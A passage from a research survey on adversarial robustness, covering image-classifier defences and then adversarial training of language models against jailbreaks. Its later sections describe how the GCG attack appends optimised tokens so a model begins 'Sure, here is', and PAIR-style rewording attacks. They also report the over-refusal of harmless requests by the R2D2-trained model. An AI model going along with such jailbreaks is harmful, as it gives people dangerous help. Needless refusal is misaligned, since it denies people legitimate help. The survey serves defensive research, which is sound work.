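and deploys the average instead of the latest version. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, combined it with CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training picture into another. Such alterations had done little for adversarial training before, but they helped when combined with averaging. With extra photographs as well, a very large network reached 66.56%.

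### Images from generative models

The Tiny Images collection was a poor basis for further work because its owners had withdrawn it over offensive content. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues replaced it with generated images in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021). They first trained an ordinary classifier and an image generator using only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They then used the classifier to label the generated images, and adversarially trained a new network on a mixture of real and generated images.

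Their best generator was DDPM, a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce an image. A network trained with 100 million of its images reached 66.10% robust accuracy, compared with 57.14% for an earlier network of the same design trained without extra images.

Generated images help even though the generator adds no information about cats or trucks that is missing from the training set. The training set already contains most of what a classifier needs to label new pictures, as shown by the ordinary network's 95.68% accuracy. But adversarial training needs more points in the space of images at which to enforce a stable answer. The generator provides these extra images, and the ordinary network labels them.

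Even very poor generated images can help. Gowal and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the pixel values of each class and drew a million blurry samples from it. Adding these to the real images raised robust accuracy by almost a percentage point. The table compares these samples with images from four proper generators. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how far the statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better.

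| Source of a million extra images | FID | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.44% |
| Normal distribution for each class | 117.62 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 60.73% |

DDPM did best even though StyleGAN2 had a slightly better FID, and one likely reason is that DDPM's images were more varied. Gowal and colleagues searched equal numbers of training, test and other generated images for the closest match to each generated image. For DDPM, the match was a training image 29.29% of the time and a test image 29.17% of the time, so its images were not near-copies of the training set. Blending pairs of training images, a common alternative, produced images whose closest match was a training image 90% of the time. When Rebuffi and colleagues tested three generators without weight averaging, only DDPM's images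 prevented robust overfitting.

In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Wang, Pang and colleagues kept almost the same training method but switched to a newer diffusion model, EDM. Its images look no different from DDPM's to a person, but they have a better FID, 1.97 instead of 3.17. With a million EDM images, a medium-sized network reached 63.35%, about what Gowal and colleagues had achieved with the same design and 100 million DDPM images. The largest network reached 65.54% with a million images, 67.92% with 5 million and 70.69% with 50 million, though it was also trained longer on the larger sets.

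Generated images improve robustness much more when the generator was trained on more real images. Wang and colleagues tested this on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. A network trained without generated images had 21.56% robust accuracy. Adding a million images from a generator trained only on TinyImageNet raised this to 23.40%, while a million from a generator trained on all of ImageNet raised it to 31.30%. Generated images therefore help adversarial training use the information in the generator's training data, but they don't make up for information missing from that data.

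### The CIFAR-10 record

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reported the highest score to date in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). These are the main steps in the record at a budget of 8/255. In the networks' names, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width relative to a standard design.

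| Year | Extra training images | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 500,000 photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | photographs from the same collection | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | 50 million generated | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

More data and larger networks both raised scores. The 2020 network, from Gowal's group at DeepMind, scored 57.14% without the extra photographs, which added almost nine points. A WideResNet-28-10 that the same group trained with extra photographs scored 62.76%, three points less than the larger network. Increasing size helped more among smaller networks. With 100 million generated images, a small ResNet-18 scored 58.50%, a WideResNet-28-10 scored 63.38% and a WideResNet-70-16 scored 66.10%.

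The 73.71% score still led RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table in April 2026, and none of the CIFAR-10 networks that Bunzel surveyed in July 2026 was published after 2024. Bunzel names a MeanSparse network as the most robust, but uses its score from before the evaluators' tailored attack. Wang and colleagues' 2023 network still leads RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table with 42.66%.

### A scaling law and a ceiling near 90%

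Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether larger networks and more data could eventually solve the problem. They trained eight sizes of network, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula to the loss on attacked test images:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants the researchers estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that remains however large they get. B and E depend on the quality of the generated images, and both are lowest for images with an FID of zero, which would be statistically indistinguishable from real ones.

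The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size, N, and dataset size, D. Training takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, compared with about 6 × N × D for an ordinary language model. With good images, N and D should increase at nearly the same rate, so 100 times as much computation calls for a network about 9 times larger and a dataset about 11 times larger. By this standard, Wang and colleagues' network was too large for its dataset. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million and scored 71.59%, almost a point higher.

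For their record, they used 300 million different generated images, repeated some to reach 500 million, and mixed in real CIFAR-10 pictures. This took more than 10²¹ operations. They estimate that human-level robustness would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. The estimate extends the fitted curve to about a billion times more computation than the record run, so it could be far off. It also assumes 2024 methods, though much of the earlier progress came from better ones.

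Even with unlimited computation and perfect images, the curve levels off at about 90% robust accuracy. To find out why, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three team members classified the attacked versions and got about 64% right on average. If they had got the other 7,371 images right, their accuracy over the whole test set would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

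The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the attacked picture no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Some were too unclear to identify. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

This undermines the assumption that a budget of 8/255 never changes what a picture shows. Attacks on ordinary networks seldom fool people who have time to look, but a robust network responds to shapes that people also use to recognize objects, so an attack on it has to alter those shapes. If the attack makes a picture of a horse look like something else, the network should not be scored as correct for still calling it a horse.

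The figure of 90% is much less certain. All three participants belonged to the research team, and AutoAttack had generated the changes to fool the network rather than people. Attacking a different network would have produced different pictures and perhaps a different score. CIFAR-10 pictures are also so small that people misidentify some of them without any attack. The match with the fitted curve is suggestive, but neither number is precise enough for the match to be strong confirmation.

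### ImageNet and web-scale training

Results on larger photographs are less encouraging. The 30 ImageNet networks in Bunzel's survey had an average robust accuracy of 46.69%, even with half the perturbation budget used for CIFAR-10. Generated images also helped less in Gowal and colleagues' experiments, raising robust accuracy on ImageNet only from 44.44% to 45.30%. Realistic large images may have been harder to generate in 2021. It is not clear that ImageNet had less need of extra images, since it has fewer training images per class than CIFAR-10.

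Ordinary training on enough web images might also produce robustness by itself. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) compared 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. They altered ImageNet photographs in visible ways, such as covering them with coloured geometric patterns, adding objects or blurring them. They also tested the models on drawings and other artistic versions of the same classes. They measured how often a model got a picture wrong after classifying the original correctly.

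Each tenfold increase in training data was associated with a 3.2-point drop in this failure rate, and each tenfold increase in model size with a 13.4-point drop. The larger models also tended to have more data, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of either. Careful selection of images seemed to matter too. DINOv2-G, trained on a curated collection, had the lowest failure rate at 10.3%, and models trained on about 155 times as many web images came close but didn't match it.

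These alterations were larger and easier to see than AutoAttack's, but nobody searched for the change that would do the most damage to each model. A model can perform well on blur and patterns and still fail under PGD. For example, CLIP, an OpenAI model trained at this scale to match web pictures with captions, remains vulnerable to small adversarial changes.

### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation for the slow progress. They consider all the inputs that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence. If this set extends in almost every direction through the space of possible images, some part of it will probably lie close to any given picture, so a small change will be enough to make the network label a picture of a dog "cat".

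To sample the set, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network's confidence passes 90%. They then measure how many directions the samples vary in, using the participation ratio:

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

where each λ is the variance of the samples in one direction. If three directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 3. If the three variances are 10, 1 and 1, it is 144/102, or about 1.4, because one direction dominates.

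For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of a single class, it was about 10. An ordinary ImageNet network and CLIP both had ratios above 130,000 out of 150,528, and CLIP's was just as high for a caption of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom". Because volume typically grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, Salvatore and colleagues conclude that there are exponentially many images that a network confidently classifies as cats but a person would not. They call this exponential misalignment.

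They then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. The more robust networks had lower ratios, down to about 250, and their sets were further from random images. Most of the samples looked like noise, but a few from the most robust networks were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer. These came from the classes with the lowest ratios, between 80 and 140 in one network.

Some of the correlation may come from the sampling method. Random noise varies almost equally in every direction. A fragile network becomes confident after a tiny change to the noise, so its samples are still nearly noise and their ratio must be close to the maximum. A robust network needs larger changes, which leave more structure in the samples. The measure may therefore partly reflect robustness itself, which would make it a weaker explanation of robustness.

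A high ratio also doesn't guarantee that a set is close to other images. A tiny ball in the space of images varies equally in all 3,072 directions but is far from almost everything. Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge that dimension alone can't determine distance, so they measured distances separately. The comparison with people is uneven too, because the human figure comes from ordinary photographs, but people would also recognise a cat in many noisy or distorted pictures that no dataset includes.

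The title's claim that robustness "requires" fixing this mismatch is therefore stronger than the evidence supports. A more direct test would be to train networks specifically to have lower ratios and see whether they became more robust. None of the 18 networks was trained this way.

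## Defences with guarantees and defences that clean the input, 2018 to 2026

The CIFAR-10 record of 73.71%, like every score measured by attack, is only an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out that we can usually say only that a particular attack failed to change an adversarially trained network's prediction. A different attack may still succeed. Training has the same weakness, according to Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) in *Lipschitz Thinking*, because the loss that PGD reaches is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss.

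A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget changes the classifier's answer. A wrong answer can also have such a proof, so certified accuracy counts only the images that the classifier gets right and for which a proof exists. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because a classifier may resist every permitted change to an image even if nobody can prove it.

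### Carrying bounds through a network

A proof of robustness has to cover every image the attacker is allowed to produce at once. Interval bound propagation (IBP) does this by replacing each value passing through the network with a range. The linear classifier from the earlier training example, with weights 2 and −1 and inputs 0.5 and 0.2, can serve as a single neuron. Its total is 0.8. An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.1 can change the total by at most 0.3, so it lies between 0.5 and 1.1. A rectified linear unit leaves this range unchanged because every value in it is positive.

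The ranges from one layer are the inputs to the next, until the calculation reaches the class scores. If the correct class must lead every other class throughout its range, the image is certified. In this small two-class network, the correct class leads by a − b + 0.3:

| Quantity | Clean value | Range from IBP | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 2x₁ − x₂ | 0.8 | 0.5 to 1.1 | 0.5 to 1.1 |
| b = x₁ + x₂ | 0.7 | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
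| Lead = a − b + 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.7 |

The lead never falls below 0.1, so the network is robust here, but IBP can't prove it. IBP combines the lowest value of a, which requires x₁ to be 0.4, with the highest value of b, which requires x₁ to be 0.6, even though both neurons receive the same x₁. Such errors build up from layer to layer.

Convex relaxations keep track of these connections by bounding each neuron with linear functions of its inputs. Both neurons in the example always have positive totals, so the lead simplifies to x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.3, and the relaxation gives the true minimum of 0.1. The relaxation becomes inexact when a rectified linear unit's total, z, could be positive or negative. If z lies between −1 and 1, the relaxation bounds the output between max(0, z) and (z + 1)/2. At z = 0 the real output is 0, but the relaxation allows values up to 0.5, and IBP allows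 values up to 1.

A complete verifier removes the remaining error by splitting each such neuron into two cases, one with z positive and one with z negative. Thirty undecided neurons can produce a billion combinations. Verifiers discard many combinations early by computing bounds for whole groups at once, but the worst-case running time still grows exponentially with the size of the network.

### Training on bounds

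Adversarially trained networks are very hard to verify. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) gave a modern verifier up to ten minutes for each of 500 CIFAR-10 images. The verifier certified 1.2% of them for a PGD-trained network at a budget of 2/255, and none for another at 8/255. The same two networks had robust accuracies of 73.26% and 41.62% under AutoAttack.

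Certified training makes networks easier to verify by applying the loss to the lowest possible leads, as computed by IBP. This gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas PGD gives a lower bound. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) found that IBP's ranges are very wide for most networks, but training a network on them makes them narrow. Their method outperformed training with more sophisticated bounds. Researchers have since confirmed this odd result, which De Palma attributes to IBP's looser bounds giving a smoother loss that is easier to minimise.

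Networks with narrow ranges are usually less accurate. The five-layer RobustBench network from 2020 has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24%, close to its measured 32.64%, but it classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. Even under AutoAttack, Mądry and colleagues' network classifies almost as many correctly (44.04%).

### Combining bounds with attacks

Newer methods recover some of the lost accuracy by mixing the two kinds of training:

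loss = (1 − α) × PGD loss + α × IBP loss

When developers lower α, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack both rise. Certified accuracy also rises at first, because the network gets better at the task, but it falls sharply once the ranges become too wide to prove anything.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, replaced the PGD part with lessons from a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same design. The student sees an attacked image and learns to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher gives for the clean one. If the teacher gives "cat" 80% and "dog" 10%, the student's target is for the "cat" score to lead by ln 8, or about 2.1. An ordinary label always rewards a larger lead, and the researchers suggest that the finite target makes training smoother. These are their CIFAR-10 results under maximum-norm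 budgets:

| Budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| 2/255 | Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| 8/255 | Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

At the smaller budget the trade-off is reasonable. The student loses about nine points of clean accuracy and four points of accuracy under attack, but its robustness is proven on nearly two-thirds of the images, while training on IBP alone had certified only 55.99%. At 8/255, the budget in most of the literature, the student loses 20 points of clean accuracy, and IBP alone certifies almost as many images (35.28%).

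The highest certified accuracy at 8/255 comes from a different design, SortNet, whose layers cannot amplify a maximum-norm change. SortNet certified 40.39% without generated images, and *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) raised this to 41.78% by adding them to the training data. The best measured robust accuracy at the same budget is 73.71%, from a far larger network. Nobody knows how much of the 32-point difference comes from images on which the larger network is robust but cannot be proven so, and how much comes from adversarial examples that AutoAttack missed. Unproven robustness probably accounts for most of it, given how well earlier PGD-trained networks have held up, although certificates are meant to remove the need for such inferences.

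Certificates also depend on the software that produces them. Talluri describes SoundnessBench, a set of tests that exposed bugs in three established verifiers.

### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues' method turns any classifier, called the base classifier, into a new one without analysing the network. The new classifier adds different random noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise in each colour value follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Developers train the base classifier on noisy images because it would otherwise classify them poorly.

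Suppose the base classifier gives the most common answer with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. No change with a Euclidean norm below R can then alter the smoothed classifier's answer, where

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. If p_A is at least 0.9, then p_B is at most 0.1, and at these bounds Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28. With σ = 0.25, the certified radius is 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32. A radius of 0.5 at the same σ would require a p_A of about 0.977.

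The proof is based on the base classifier that would be easiest to fool among all those that answer "cat" on 90% of the noisy copies. An attacker who changes the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of copies by δ. The worst classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to that shift, placed so that 10% of the original cloud lies beyond it. Moving the cloud towards the boundary by 0.2 reduces the "cat" share from 90% to about 68%, and moving it by 0.32 reduces it to 50%. Any other classifier that starts at 90% keeps at least as large a "cat" share after the same shift. The formula can't be improved without further information about the base classifier, because the worst one fails just beyond R.

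Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies and used a cautious lower limit. Each certificate then has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the limit stays just below 1, which caps the radius at about 0.95 for σ = 0.25. Larger radii need more noise, and noise hides detail:

| Noise, σ | Clean accuracy on ImageNet | Euclidean radius | Certified accuracy at that radius |
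|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

At the time, no other certified defence worked on full-size ImageNet pictures. Certifying one picture took 110 seconds. A prediction without a certificate needed only about 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier gave no answer 12% of the time because the vote was too close. An attacker can make this happen more often by altering the image to bring the vote closer to a tie.

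These guarantees give little assurance against maximum-norm attacks. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 colour values, so an attacker who changes them all equally stays within a Euclidean radius of 0.5 only if each changes by less than a third of one brightness step. The usual maximum-norm budget allows each value to change by up to four steps.

### Adversarial training of the base classifier

Better training can enlarge R, because R depends on how consistent the base classifier's predictions are. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used adversarial training to do this in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. For each image, they drew one to eight noise patterns, averaged the network's probabilities over the noisy copies, and used PGD to find a change that raised the loss of that average. They then trained the network on the attacked image with the same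 noise patterns added.

The order of averaging and computing the loss matters. If two noisy copies give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 0.5 and its loss is 0.69. Averaging the two losses instead gives 1.20, mostly because of the second copy, so an attack on that average does not really target the vote. Cohen and colleagues had tried this approach without much success. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier also produced noticeably smaller certificates.

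On ImageNet, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose from 49% to 56%. The CIFAR-10 figures below use the best network for each radius:

| Euclidean radius | Training on noise | With adversarial training | With pre-training and unlabelled images as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 73% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 58% | 63% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 38% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 7% | 18% | 18% |

Adversarial training provides no guarantee in this method either. It makes the classifier give the same label to more of an input's noisy copies, and the smoothing formula converts that agreement into a proof of robustness. If PGD misses a damaging change during training, the certified radius is smaller, but the certificate is still valid.

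### Networks with limited sensitivity

Smoothing needs thousands of runs per certificate, while a network with a known Lipschitz constant needs only one. The constant, L, is the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change to its input. If the two highest class scores differ by m, no change with a Euclidean norm below m/(√2 × L) can alter the predicted class. With L = 1 and scores of 1.2 and 1.0, the certified radius is about 0.14, or 36/255, a perturbation size commonly used to test such networks.

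Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid L, but usually one too large to be useful. If each of twenty layers can double a change, L is about a million, even if the network never amplifies a change to a real input by nearly that much. Designers therefore build every layer with a constant of 1, often using orthogonal matrices, which rotate a list of numbers without stretching it. Training must also reward large differences between scores, because small differences give certificates that cover only tiny changes to the input.

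Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, made this practical for networks with up to two billion parameters by using updates that keep the matrices orthogonal. On CIFAR-10, their network certified 73.2% of images at a radius of 36/255. Enlarging the network lowered its certified accuracy, which they attribute to robust overfitting. Training on generated images solved the problem, as it had for adversarial training, and a larger network reached 81.7% certified and 92.7% clean accuracy. At a radius of 108/255, it certified 55.8%.

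On ImageNet, which remains harder, the two-billion-parameter network certified 41.2% of images at a radius of 36/255 but 22.4% at a radius of 1. Smoothing had achieved 37% at that larger radius in 2019, although its proofs hold with high probability, while the network's are certain.

The approach doesn't extend easily to transformers, the design behind current language models. Their attention layers multiply parts of the input by one another, so the effect of a small change grows with the size of the input and has no fixed limit. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

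### Cleaning the input with diffusion models

Purification tries to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the classifier, without changing the classifier itself. The survey *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023) classes it as a defence at the inference stage, when the defender controls only the inputs. Adversarial training belongs to the training stage. Purification is attractive because one purifier can protect many classifiers without retraining them and isn't tied to one kind of perturbation.

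Since 2022, the usual purifier has been a diffusion model. It adds enough random noise to mask the attacker's changes, then removes the noise step by step to recover a natural-looking picture. In 2022, Weili Nie and colleagues reported that their version, DiffPure, outperformed the best adversarially trained networks on standard benchmarks.

Such a defence is unusually hard to test because its output is random and an attacker's gradient has to pass back through every denoising step. Both are causes of obfuscated gradients. Kassis and colleagues showed in 2025, according to Talluri, that earlier evaluations had used faulty gradients and had purified each attacked image only once. With correct gradients and enough random draws, the apparent robustness collapsed, even when the defender purified an image several times and took a majority vote. A second group, which built a testing tool called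 DiffHammer, independently reached the same conclusion.

Testing each image only once overstates the protection of any defence that uses randomness. If an adversarial image gets through 10% of the time, the defence appears to give 90% protection in a single trial, but an attacker who can submit the image ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. PGD-trained networks don't have this weakness because they always give the same answer to the same image. The 2025 results cover only images, so purifiers for sound and text remain untested in this way.

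Diffusion models have done better inside randomised smoothing. The radius formula assumes nothing about the base classifier, so a developer can put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier and certify the two as one. The denoiser recovers much of the accuracy lost to the noise, and the guarantee doesn't depend on gradients. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) compares methods on ImageNet. Only those with diffusion models certified more images than the paper's own method, which runs 9 to 12 times faster. In the same comparison, smoothing with an adversarially trained classifier certified 45% of images at a radius of 1.

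## Adversarial training of language models, 2022 to 2025

Adversarial training for images uses small changes to pixel values, and text has no equivalent. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can swap one token for another but can't change a token by 3%, so PGD doesn't apply directly. Norm budgets don't carry over either, because deleting "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a paraphrase can keep the meaning even if it replaces every word.

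The correct output is also harder to define. Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help making weapons, and to help with the rest. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. It can be any length and needn't resemble the plain request. A person or another model then has to judge whether the answer is harmful, so the attack success rate depends partly on the judge. In *HarmBench*, a public test with 510 harmful behaviours, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found that changing how much text the model writes before it is judged could shift the rate by up to 30%.

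A model that refused every request would resist every jailbreak, just as no attack can change the output of a program that always answers "cat" on CIFAR-10. Researchers therefore also measure how many harmless requests a model still answers, which is the counterpart of clean accuracy.

### A filter trained on people's attacks

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at the nonprofit Redwood Research used one language model to read three sentences of a story and write a fourth. A second model, the classifier, had to block any new sentence in which a character was injured. The researchers chose injuries as a harmless stand-in for outcomes so bad that a system must avoid even one. No automated attack was good enough for this problem at the time, so they paid people to attack the classifier.

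They trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled passages of fan fiction and then ran three rounds of attack and retraining. In the first round, contractors wrote 1,492 passages intended to describe an injury without the classifier detecting it. In the second, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 paraphrased the passages the classifier had missed. In the last, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

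The table shows the average time a contractor needed to find an injury that the classifier missed:

| Classifier | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After all three rounds | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

The 44-minute figure has a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes. Attacks on the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier classifiers, which suggests that most of its remaining weaknesses were old ones rather than side effects of the training.

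Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary passages. The original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries. Both had very strict thresholds and rejected about a quarter of the harmless passages, but this hardly affected the quality of the stories because the model writing them could write another sentence.

The remaining failures were also milder. In a small sample, the worst failure before adversarial training implied that a character had lost a hand, while the worst one afterwards implied only that someone's father had died earlier. But when the researchers attacked the final classifier, they found cases of direct injury that the contractors had not. One person could still beat the filter in under an hour, so it was far from fully reliable.

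### The cost of searching for prompts

In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues automated the search for jailbreaks with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). The attack adds a string of tokens to the end of a harmful request and adjusts them until the model is likely to begin its answer with a chosen phrase, such as "Sure, here is". Each step has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient with respect to the added tokens, and use it to shortlist replacements.
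2. Run the model on several hundred versions of the prompt, each with one token replaced.
3. Keep the version that makes the chosen phrase most likely.

The second part is necessary because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, so it is only a rough guide to what happens when one token replaces another. This part also takes most of the computation. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ ten-token endings, which is too many to try.

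According to Mazeika and colleagues, GCG took 20 minutes to produce one attack prompt for a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100, a leading AI chip of the time. An earlier group had avoided this computation by training on a fixed set of attack prompts, which did not adapt as the model changed, but the training was unsuccessful.

### R2D2: training on optimised prompts

Mazeika and colleagues reduced the cost with a method called R2D2, which borrows an idea from free adversarial training on images. R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts throughout training. At each update it picks eight, improves them with five GCG steps and trains on the results. Every 50 updates it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied. For an attacked prompt x′, the loss is

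−ln(1 − p(harmful answer | x′)) − ln p(refusal | x′) + ordinary loss

The first term pushes the model away from the answer the attacker wants, and the second pushes it towards a fixed refusal. The third is the usual training loss on harmless conversations, which stops the model from learning to refuse everything.

Training with R2D2 took 500 updates and 16 hours on eight A100 chips, or 128 chip-hours. Running GCG from scratch for the same 4,000 prompts would have taken over 1,300 chip-hours. GCG attacks succeeded 5.9% of the time against the R2D2 model, compared with 31.8% against Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the most robust models at the time. R2D2 helped less against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewording the request after reading the replies. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that training may need to include several different kinds of attack.

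Their 5.9% and 31.8% come from different models, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of R2D2. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) made a closer comparison, testing the R2D2 model beside Zephyr 7B, which has the same base model and similar training but without adversarial prompts. On 40 harmful behaviours, GCG succeeded 75% of the time against Zephyr and never against R2D2. But R2D2 answered only 42.5% of 40 harmless requests, all of which Zephyr answered.

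The R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" The harmful requests in its training data were mostly blunt commands, and it had partly learned to refuse that style of request. As a result, harmful requests worded politely succeeded 12.5% of the time without any optimisation.

Standard tests had hidden the problem. A deployed chat model receives each message inside a template that marks where the user's turn begins and ends. Evaluators had used this template when testing for jailbreaks but left it out of some common tests of general knowledge, so the model was cautious during the jailbreak tests but helpful during those knowledge tests.

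### Perturbing word embeddings

Xhonneux and colleagues avoided the search over tokens altogether. A language model begins by converting each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the attacker in their method changes those numbers directly. Each token's embedding may move by up to ε in the Euclidean norm, so PGD works as it does on images. The attack takes ten gradient steps towards a particular harmful answer, and training then lowers

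−ln p(safe answer | x + δ) + ln p(harmful answer | x + δ) + ordinary loss

where δ is the change to the embeddings. The second term could fall without limit as the harmful answer became less likely, so the method largely stops rewarding the model beyond a cut-off. Xhonneux and colleagues call this version CAT.

A second version, CAPO, sets a finite target instead. It measures how far training has shifted the model's preference from the harmful answer to the safe one, relative to the original model on the unattacked prompt:

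h = ln [p(safe | x + δ) / p₀(safe | x)] − ln [p(harmful | x + δ) / p₀(harmful | x)]

loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

Here p₀ is the original model's probability. With β = 0.25 the target for h is 2, so the odds of the safe answer over the harmful one should be about 7.4 times those in the original model. Because this keeps the model close to the original, CAPO needs no extra data on harmless conversations.

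Each attack takes 20 forward and backward passes, compared with 2,570 for R2D2. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that R2D2 needs at least 299 times as many passes over a whole training run, but they assumed that it trains for 2,000 updates. With the 500 updates that Mazeika and colleagues report, R2D2 needs about 75 times as many passes as CAPO and 177 times as many as CAT.

Nobody can type the altered embeddings, since they mostly match no real token. Real jailbreaks, meanwhile, can add whole paragraphs, which lie far outside the budget. It was therefore not obvious that this training would help against actual prompts, but it did:

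| Model | Harmless requests answered | GCG success | PAIR success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 100% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Zephyr-type model with R2D2 | 42.5% | 0% | 60% |
| Zephyr 7B with CAT | 99% | 5% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 87.5% | 90% |
| Mistral 7B with CAT | 100% | 17.5% | 77.5% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 97.5% | 25% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini with CAT | 65% | 5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini with CAPO | 90% | 0% | 0% |

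(The paper's text gives 40% rather than 60% for R2D2 under PAIR. The 99% can't be exact, as there were only 40 harmless requests.)

CAT gave Mistral little protection against PAIR and gave Phi-3-Mini none, and it made Phi-3-Mini refuse many requests. Its advantage over R2D2 on harmless requests also depends on which requests are tested. When the researchers put 5,700 general-knowledge questions to the models inside the chat template, R2D2 refused 308, the CAT version of Zephyr refused 217, and the original Zephyr refused none.

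Training with the same loss but no attack gave almost no robustness, so the robustness came from the perturbations. A single large gradient step seemed to work about as well as ten, but the researchers tested the one-step version only against GCG. One-step training had misled researchers on images, so the GCG test alone can't rule out gradient masking.

Researchers have since built on both versions. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, a 2025 method that adds some real attack prompts to the embedding attacks and takes about as long to run. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proposes an explanation for why protection against embedding attacks carries over to real attack prompts.

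### Perturbing internal activations

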